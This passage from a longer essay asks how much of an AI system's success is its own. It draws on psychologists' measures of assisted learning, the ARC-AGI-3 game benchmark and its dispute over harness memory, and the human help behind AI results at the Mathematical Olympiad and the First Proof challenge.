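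Armstrong answered that this was why an AI's origin mattered. An observer could be sure that its intelligence was general only if it had developed such skills "without bolt-ons". The reader thought this condition was sufficient but not necessary. A system might have acquired special modules before its general intelligence became powerful, and humans seem to be like this. People see, move and understand speech with parts of the brain that evolved for those purposes. Their general intelligence could not easily replace these parts, since engineers had spent hundreds of person-years trying to write programs that do the same things and had failed in some areas.

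Someone else pointed out that people can also learn skills they did not evolve to have, such as flying planes. A pilot relies on eyesight and balance that evolved for other purposes, but has no evolved module for landing an aircraft. This suggests a fairer rule than banning bolt-ons, which is to allow any special modules and choose a task that none of them covers, as with the Kludge AI. If the system writes and attaches its own ball-catching program, that program counts as the system's own work.

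Another commenter distinguished knowledge from adaptability, which Armstrong's test did not. The commenter defined knowledge as the range of environments an agent has already adapted to, and adaptability as how quickly it finds good actions in a new one. Building an agent with a particular piece of knowledge requires the designer to be adaptable, but not the agent. For example, a lookup table carved in stone could contain everything needed for a conversation and still be unable to adapt.

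The commenter accepted that a learner could be taught. An adaptable program would still have to take in thousands of conversations before it could pass the Turing test, and the commenter had learned English in much the same way. But instruction varies in quality, and a lesson that suits one learner may not suit another, so the commenter wanted the quality of the instruction, or its match with the learner, to be part of the test.

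A simple count of lessons can mislead. If one system learns a game from 20 well-chosen examples and another needs 200 confusing ones, the difference may be due to the teachers. A tester can give both systems the same lessons, preferably several sets by different teachers in case one set suits one system better.

### How psychologists measure assisted performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wanted to see how children think when nobody has taught them the answer, so he asked questions that were far too hard for them. He might ask a five-year-old why the sun doesn't fall down. His method was close to an unaided test on new problems.

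The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, thought the approach was mistaken. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a recent translation, he objects that Piaget treated children's thinking as if it developed independently of teaching. Long before school, children learn to speak from their parents, learn facts by asking adults questions, and have some experience of adding and dividing things. By the time children can talk, a tester can no longer study their thinking as it would be without teaching.

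Vygotsky suggested measuring the effect of help instead of trying to remove it. New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development* quotes his definition of the zone as the distance between what a child can solve independently and what the child can solve with guidance from an adult or more capable peers. Suppose two children, working alone, can both solve problems at a typical eight-year-old's level. With the same guidance, one reaches a twelve-year-old's level and the other a nine-year-old's. An unaided test would give them equal scores, although one can do far more with help.

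However, a large gap may mean either that the child learns quickly or that the adult is supplying the answers, as von Osten unknowingly did for his horse. The tester has to control what the helper contributes and see what the child can do afterwards.

#### Counting hints

Dynamic assessment is a family of tests that include teaching. According to the reference article *Dynamic Assessment*, one of its aims is to measure how much teaching, and what kind, a child needs to learn a rule. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, presented an early approach. In the version that uses graduated prompts, the test goes roughly like this:

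1. The child tries a problem without help.
2. After a wrong answer, the tester gives the first of several hints written in advance.
3. If the child is still wrong, the tester gives a more explicit hint, and so on.
4. The tester records how many hints the child needed, and moves on to further problems.

Because the hints are the same for everyone, a friendly tester can't give a child extra help. The number of hints needed on each problem also shows whether the child is learning. Suppose Anna needs 6, 3, 1 and 0 hints on four problems with the same rule, while Ben needs 2 on each. Anna needs more hints in total, 10 to Ben's 8, but by the end only she can solve such problems alone.

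Later studies found that children of high and average ability needed different numbers of prompts. In one experiment with picture analogies, children who trained with graduated prompts improved more than those who got only feedback, and children who were better at mathematics also improved more. There is weaker evidence that such tests help teachers decide what to do next. Gains from training general mental functions in a laboratory have tended not to carry over to the classroom.

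### Toddlers and apes

People may be unusual mainly in how well they learn from each other. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children came from a German city, the apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, and none had seen the tests before. Some tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, were physical and involved space, quantities or causes. Others were social and involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, or understanding what someone sees or wants.

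| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin in both areas. Instead, they were level with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and far ahead on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for taking part in a culture, which appear early and allow children to acquire other skills. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, since the children also did better on the causal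 tasks that did not involve handling a tool.

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), Frans de Waal and three other primate researchers doubted that the comparison was fair. They objected that the children heard spoken instructions, sat with or near a parent who might have given unconscious cues, and had a tester of their own species, while the apes had none of these advantages. Other experiments had shown that apes learn socially from familiar apes.

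In a reply published alongside that letter, Herrmann and colleagues argued that most of these advantages would have helped the children on physical tasks too. They said only the tester's species could explain why the gap was confined to social tasks, and they had chosen tasks on which earlier research found little difference between human and ape partners. The children were also shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects. The reply is convincing about the overall pattern, but less convincing about the 10% score for social learning. That score comes from only three trials per animal, and Herrmann and colleagues themselves said that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way.

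The tie between apes and children on physical tasks may also hide real differences, because the same tests barely separate apes from monkeys. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get results largely comparable with those of apes.

Even with these doubts, the study is a good reason to allow teaching in the test, since banning it would exclude one of the abilities that most clearly distinguish people from chimpanzees.

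### Three criteria and three learners

Psychologists' methods and the arguments over bolt-ons suggest three ways to tell learning from help. The tester can check whether the learner solves problems that nobody taught, how much teaching the learner needed, and how well the learner does after the teacher leaves. Three learners show how far to trust each check: a student who crammed for an exam, an apprentice joiner who spent four years with a master, and a pretrained language model.

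| | Crammed student | Apprentice | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves untaught problems | Rarely | Yes, within the trade | Often, but hard to verify |
| Needed little teaching | No | No | Not in training; sometimes for a new task |
| Performs after the teacher leaves | Yes, on the taught problems | Yes | Yes for training; not always for later lessons |

#### Transfer to untaught problems

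Suppose the student has memorised solutions to 50 puzzles about dominoes, including the one with the missing corners. The examiner removes one red square and one black square. The student remembers that a board with two missing squares is impossible to cover, and gives that answer. But dominoes can cover this board, whichever red square and black square are missing. A student who had understood the argument about colours would at least see that it no longer applies.

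A good apprentice can build a staircase for a crooked old house, even though it differs from every staircase the master built. The same apprentice may be hopeless at plumbing, so we should expect skills to transfer only within some range.

That range should not be too wide, because people transfer less than teachers often hope. Vygotsky describes experiments by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike and others in which practice at judging the length of short lines did not help adults judge long ones, and speed at addition was unrelated to speed at finding antonyms. Others, such as the psychologist Kurt Koffka, thought that a pupil who learns one operation may also grasp a principle with much wider uses. The checkerboard argument is one such principle, but Thorndike's results suggest that learners won't always make that leap. A fair tester would give people the same lessons as the machine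 and see how far they get.

It is hard to find a problem that a pretrained model hasn't already been taught. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that tests such as the SAT and the bar exam don't distinguish an AI that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

#### Amount of teaching

Needing a lot of teaching doesn't show that a learner lacks ability. The apprentice needed four years and thousands of corrections, but the resulting skill is the apprentice's, not the master's. It is still a bad sign that the crammed student needed a separate lesson for almost every problem, so the amount of teaching works better for comparing learners than as a condition they must meet.

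It also matters when the count starts. A model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it may then learn a new format from two examples in a prompt. An adult who learns a card game in ten minutes also benefits from decades of earlier learning. To measure how well either learns something new, the tester should start the count at the first lesson on the new subject.

#### After the teacher leaves

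This criterion detects success that depends on a helper who is still present, but not cramming, since the student can recite the 50 memorized solutions alone. The questions asked after the teacher leaves therefore have to be new.

An apprentice passes most clearly here, because an apprenticeship is meant to produce someone who can work without the master. A pretrained model retains what it learned in training without further help from its developers, but it normally retains a lesson from a user's conversation only while the text remains in its prompt, unless a harness saves it.

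A tester could combine the criteria by inventing a subject, such as the grammar of a made-up language, and teaching it to the model and a group of adults with the same prepared lessons and hints. A day later, without the teacher present, the tester would give them all sentences of a kind the lessons did not cover. The tester would have to decide what the model may keep overnight. A model that keeps its own notes is in the same position as an adult with a notebook, but if someone pastes the full lessons back into its prompt, it is still getting the teacher's help.

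## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to continue his work on ARC, and in March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games. The games come with no stated rules or goal and no teacher, so a player has to work out each game by playing it. The benchmark is the most explicit attempt so far to test machines on new problems without help. The best score rose from 0.5% in the spring to 100% in November, but only under one of two sets of testing rules. Under the other, the best model reached about 81%.

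### The puzzles that came first

Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles of 2019, which the foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1, remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The foundation's April 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, recounts their history. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and competitors mostly followed that approach for the next three years. Making language models larger barely helped. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with a model that trained further during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made progress. For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

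ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles look the same but need more steps of reasoning and take a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. AI systems reached high scores on it much sooner than they had on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize foundation's list of scores, *Results*, shows 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Practice probably accounts for some of this progress. OpenAI told the foundation that it had used 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset to train a preview version of o3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. The evidence for Google's Gemini 3 comes from its reasoning, in which it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the foundation's prompt had presented the puzzles as grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

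That is good evidence that Google's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3 had seen the secret puzzles, since the public ones use the same code. A developer can also prepare a model for the secret puzzles without having access to them. The developer has a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the style of ARC, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked. A secret puzzle will then usually resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it, and concluded that secret problems must differ in kind from the public ones.

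### The games

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and many games use only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model receives each screen as text. Its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". The rest explains only how to send a move and that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model has to discover everything else, including what counts as winning.

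In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container to the right position and use it to paint a copy of a small picture. The games have meaningless code names because a name like "paint bucket" would be a hint. Like the earlier puzzles, the games require only core knowledge, so they don't use letters, digits or conventions such as green for "go".

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic moves. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To guard against wins by luck, the designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps. They wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed a higher rate on first levels. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 tries.

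The foundation divided the games into three sets:

- **25 public games**, which anyone can play and which show what the benchmark is like.
- **55 semi-private games**, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. It has to send these games to the companies' servers, so it makes the companies agree not to keep the data.
- **55 fully private games**, which it uses for a prize competition and shows to very few people.

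The games are less varied than one would expect from their number. They all use one type of screen and a handful of buttons, and they all require the player to work out hidden rules. Like General Game Playing, ARC-AGI-3 is much better at presenting new problems than varied ones.

### The people who set the standard

The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where they tried 414 candidate games. They got no instructions and had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. Ten people tried each game. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. Successful players typically needed about eight minutes.

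The foundation often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true because it chose only games that at least two out of ten people had solved. A typical person would not necessarily solve all 135. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

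By that figure, an early model that scored 8% was still far behind ordinary people, but the gap was 40 points rather than the 92 between its score and 100%.

### How the scoring works

The foundation scores a player by how few actions it needs in a game it has never seen. The foundation uses this count in place of Chollet's measure of experience, which can't be computed. A system that tries everything until something works will need many more actions than one that quickly understands the game.

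For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they used, and takes the one in the middle (or just above, when there is no exact middle). A level the AI does not finish scores zero. The score for the game is then a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

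Suppose a game has five levels, with a human baseline of 10 actions on each. An AI needs 10 actions for the first level, 20 for the second and 40 for the third, and then gets stuck:

| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
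| **Total** | **15** | | | **1.6875** |

The game score is 1.6875 / 15, or 11.25%. If the foundation counted only completed levels, with the same weights, this AI would get 6/15, or 40%. Without the squaring it would get about 18%. An AI can therefore score low despite a fair amount of success. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. It also stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This saves money and barely lowers the AI's score, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%.

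(The foundation's examples use five levels, but its design rules call for at least six. With a sixth level, the weights would add up to 21, and the same AI would score about 8%.)

The limit of 1.15 stops an AI from earning a huge bonus by finding a two-move trick. The foundation says an AI can earn at most 115% on a level, but its formula squares the limit, which allows about 132%. A separate rule caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels completed. Within that cap, an AI can make up for being slower than people on some levels by being quicker on others, so it can score 100% without matching people on every level.

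The scoring standard has also changed. At the launch in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that extra speed did not raise the score. The April rules make it slightly easier for machines to score well, but this made no practical difference at first because every model scored close to zero under either version.

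Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Between moves, a model can reason for as long as it likes, or work through hundreds of possible continuations, without lowering its score. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs, but the score doesn't measure thinking time or expense.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A system overfits when it does well on a test for reasons that won't carry over to anything else. The foundation names two ways this could happen with ARC-AGI-3.

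Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular games. To show how easy this is, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made. The program is a small version of Block's lookup table. Because this kind of preparation is so easy, the official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for games of this general type. A developer might train it on thousands of imitations, or write a harness with advice on how to explore a grid. It could then do well even on secret games, but the credit would belong largely to the people who prepared it.

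In 2025, before the full release of ARC-AGI-3, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs won a small competition by scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a specialist system, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried as many of those as it could to find a winning combination. A few months later, the best language models scored 0.5% or less on the semi-private set. The two scores come from different games, and hardly anyone would take StochasticGoose's higher score as evidence that it was closer to general intelligence.

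The foundation therefore announced in April that official scores would come from models that nobody had specially prepared, all given the same short prompt and no harness. It reasoned that people at the testing centre solve the games without a briefing, and a future AGI should be able to do the same.

### An experiment with hand-made harnesses

The foundation supported this rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

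The jump on TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could already read the screens and send moves correctly, since neither the screens nor the way of sending moves changed, so something else had held it back. The foundation also concluded that a harness's gains on games its builders have seen do not carry over to games they haven't, but the evidence for this is weaker. The foundation gave the researchers three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 may have been new to them. If it was, the 97.1% is an example of a harness working on an unfamiliar game. Two games with opposite results are also too few to show how common either result is.

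The Duke harness let the model write short programs to search a record of past screens and pick out what it needed. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the full record would soon fill the space available in the model's prompt. This help is closer to a good memory than to a set of instructions for winning. The same issue came up a few months later in a much bigger dispute.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When the foundation published its April paper, Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. The next models also scored below 0.5%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

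The foundation reviewed 160 recorded games to see what went wrong, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the findings. The models often identified what a single action did but could not combine such facts to work out how the whole game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

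The models also mistook new games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball and a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. A person who knows Breakout would be unlikely to make this mistake. The failure is revealing in a test of new problems because the models' extensive knowledge misled them.

Scores rose quickly in the summer, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved. It also worked out equations for reflections by itself, which is one sign of better understanding.

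OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It scored 62.7% under the same conditions as the earlier models and 99.9% with different software around it.

### OpenAI's complaint about memory

The different software resulted from a disagreement that began in July. Bigio and Sanders were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open math problems but did very badly at simple games, so they looked at how the foundation ran the model.

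They found that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans and theories behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part.

They then turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. In one game it went from never getting past the first level to completing all six.

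Neither score would qualify for the official leaderboard, because the games were public. The comparison is still fair, because any prior exposure GPT-5.6 Sol had to the games was the same in both conditions.

The foundation replied that it used a standard approach, without any company's special settings, so that it could compare models fairly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether the foundation had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The article's headline can mislead because it compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games with Opus 5's official score on the semi-private ones.

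### One model with two scores

By September the foundation had decided to report both conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and keeps only the model's own notes from move to move, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for each level of effort that a user can ask the model to put into reasoning:

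| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little, but the difference between the columns is large enough to matter. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

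The top row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If "none" means that Astra did no private reasoning, the adapter had no private reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. In that case, most of the gain must have come from keeping a better record of the game itself.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and it averaged about half as many. The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next.

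Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Every Astra run exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

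### The later models

Other companies caught up during the autumn. The foundation's list does not say which harness each score came from, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports separate Standard scores for three of the newer models:

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
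| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. Fable 5.2 may be better at writing down what it will need later, which matters much less when the harness stores everything important.

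Many other models still do badly. In October and November the foundation listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Although Inkling 2 Small nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (81.7% against 83.9%), Sonnet 5.5 scored far higher on the games, at 72.4%. Some of the gap on the games may come from the harness, but success at the puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee success at the games.

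### Whether preserved reasoning is help

The foundation originally objected to harnesses because people could write part of the solution into them. That objection does not apply to the adapter, whose memory features contain no advice about games. OpenAI built these features for long conversations and programming work, and any paying developer can use them.

The forwarding test from the discussion of outside help leads to the same conclusion. A trivial program that took Astra's place and only passed screens to the adapter would win nothing, because the adapter doesn't suggest moves. Astra produced every theory and plan that the adapter preserves.

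A comparison with people supports the same conclusion. A human tester who suspects that the blue square is a key still remembers this on the next move. Under the Standard harness, the model is more like a person who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on a notebook. Most people would do worse under those conditions, and the foundation did not ask any of its testers to play under them.

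The line between a model and its harness is also somewhat arbitrary. The foundation predicted in April that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their products. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which started as an outside prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI had built compaction into its ordinary interface, the foundation would have tested it as part of the model from the start.

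Even the April "no harness" rule allowed some memory, because according to the prompt, the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Every test needs some kind of harness to show the model the screen, pass on its move and control how much of the past it sees.

The foundation has two good reasons to keep the Standard score anyway. First, each company's adapter is different, so adapter scores compare whole products and cannot show which underlying model is better. Second, the foundation cannot see the preserved reasoning. It had already acknowledged in April that a model might be using its own tools behind the company's interface, and the more that is hidden, the more a tester has to take the company's word that nothing else is helping the model.

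The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness. This requirement is less convincing because passing that way takes good note-taking, a useful skill that people didn't need to pass the test.

The adapter score therefore seems the better measure of whether a system can solve new problems without outside help, because the memory is the system's own, just as a person's is. The Standard score measures only how well a model performs when all it retains is what it wrote down.

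The foundation also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that would raise more serious doubts because it let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules and another to predict the patrols. These programs are not outside help, since Astra wrote them itself, but the human testers had no computer to program and no notepad. The foundation sensibly treats these results as the work of a model with tools and does not compare them with the human scores.

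### Practice on similar games

Neither harness can show whether a model practised on similar games before the test. Such practice is the second kind of overfitting, and it is a bigger problem for the 99.9% than the adapter is. The foundation can read a harness's code, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

By September, developers had had more than five months to study the public games, and OpenAI's July article shows that its staff had looked at them closely. Astra's success therefore shows developer-aware generalization only to the extent that the secret games differ from the public ones. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the public games.

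The foundation has given two accounts of which games are harder. In April it described the public games as easier than the secret ones for both people and AI, and said that the secret games used a wider range of rules with little overlap. In its current policy, it says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the older account. Later models may differ, and a game that is easy for people may be hard for a machine, but the policy doesn't explain the change.

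Whether the public games are easier or harder than the other set matters because the foundation looks for overfitting by comparing scores on the two. A model should score higher on easier public games even if it has never seen them, whereas a higher score on harder ones suggests that it has practised on them. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, there is almost no gap to examine.

If Astra had become much better at learning in general, it should also have improved on other tests. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of varied tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It did better on long office tasks and worse on several other things, including a set of tasks weighted by economic value. This looks more like a large improvement in one area than a general one. However, such an index may depend mostly on knowledge and familiar skills,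 which faster learning would not improve much.

Ordinary video games provide some evidence on the other side. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8%, beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that was not designed as a test for AI and came out after the model's training data ended. But it is the sequel to a popular game that people have written a lot about, so it was far less strange to the model than the grids of ARC-AGI-3.

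A better check would be to have different designers build new games in another format, perhaps with written clues or three dimensions, and test Astra and untrained people on them. Astra would do much worse than the people if it had only learned to play small grid games, but not if it could learn games in general.

### Why the foundation does not call it AGI

When Astra came out, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a more cautious statement from the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman also announced online that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning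 that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to be useful for comparing them.

That last claim is correct for the leading models with the adapter, but it was premature on the Standard harness, where the best model still missed almost a fifth of the points three months later.

The foundation agreed that Astra was a major step forward but did not claim it was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's reason is that the games are a small and tidy part of the world. They have a fixed format, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Few problems outside games are like this. For example, there is no definite point at which a person starting a business or caring for a sick relative has succeeded.

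In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

The foundation was consistent in treating low scores as evidence that machines were far from AGI without treating a high score as evidence that they had reached it. If AGI requires the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, a system that can't do so is not an AGI, but a system that can may still lack something else AGI requires. The foundation had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

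The low scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. The foundation presented them as a measure of how far the models were from human intelligence, but OpenAI's July experiment showed that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap came from how the test handled its memory. With its memory intact, the model scored about ten points below the average human tester on the public games. Its official score at the time was 7.8%, against 100% for humans.

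The foundation is already working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports it hopes to release early in 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than games, because designers know how a game is won and can count the moves, but nobody can specify in advance what a new idea should be.

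## Judging how much of an open-ended achievement was the machine's own

AI systems also produce new results outside benchmarks, such as proofs, protein designs and academic papers. These can be better evidence than a game score, because the answer to a previously unsolved problem can't be in the training data. But nobody sets rules in advance on how much people may help. Outsiders have to work out afterwards what people contributed, and they often rely on accounts from people with a stake in the answer.

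### Gold medals at the Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six, enough for a gold medal. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that Google's Gemini solved the same five.

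According to OpenAI's statement, which Willison also quotes, the model had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access, and three former medallists marked its proofs. Google disclosed that it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on the Olympiad.

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, responded on Mastodon. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, his main point was that what AI can do depends on how people test it. He asked readers to imagine a national team whose leader gives the students several days for each problem, lets them use textbooks and the internet, and has all six work together. The leader might also rewrite the problems, suggest promising approaches, submit only the best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if no solution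 is good. The students would still have produced every solution, but a team that would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold.

Selection alone can make a large difference. If each of the six students had an independent 30% chance of solving a hard problem, at least one of them would solve it about 88% of the time. Scientific American points out that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, an advantage no student had.

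The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not confirm the companies' methods, how much computing they used or whether people had been involved. One of the competition's graders wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claim of "official" grading was a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few graders is very different from going through the full official process.

Tao's quiet withdrawal is the hardest of these advantages for an outsider to detect. In summer 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, each success would have cost up to $20,000 once failures were included, and the model's success rate would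 have been 10%.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test closer to real research by publishing ten questions that had come up in their own work (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. They wanted to know what AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop" and asked participants to share full transcripts, but participants ran the tests themselves.

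OpenAI entered a model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company described its supervision as "limited" and listed what its staff had done:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
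- For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

OpenAI's model also changed during the week. It could solve two of the problems at first and more as training continued, so several versions contributed to the entry. OpenAI initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably right, but later withdrew one. It admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

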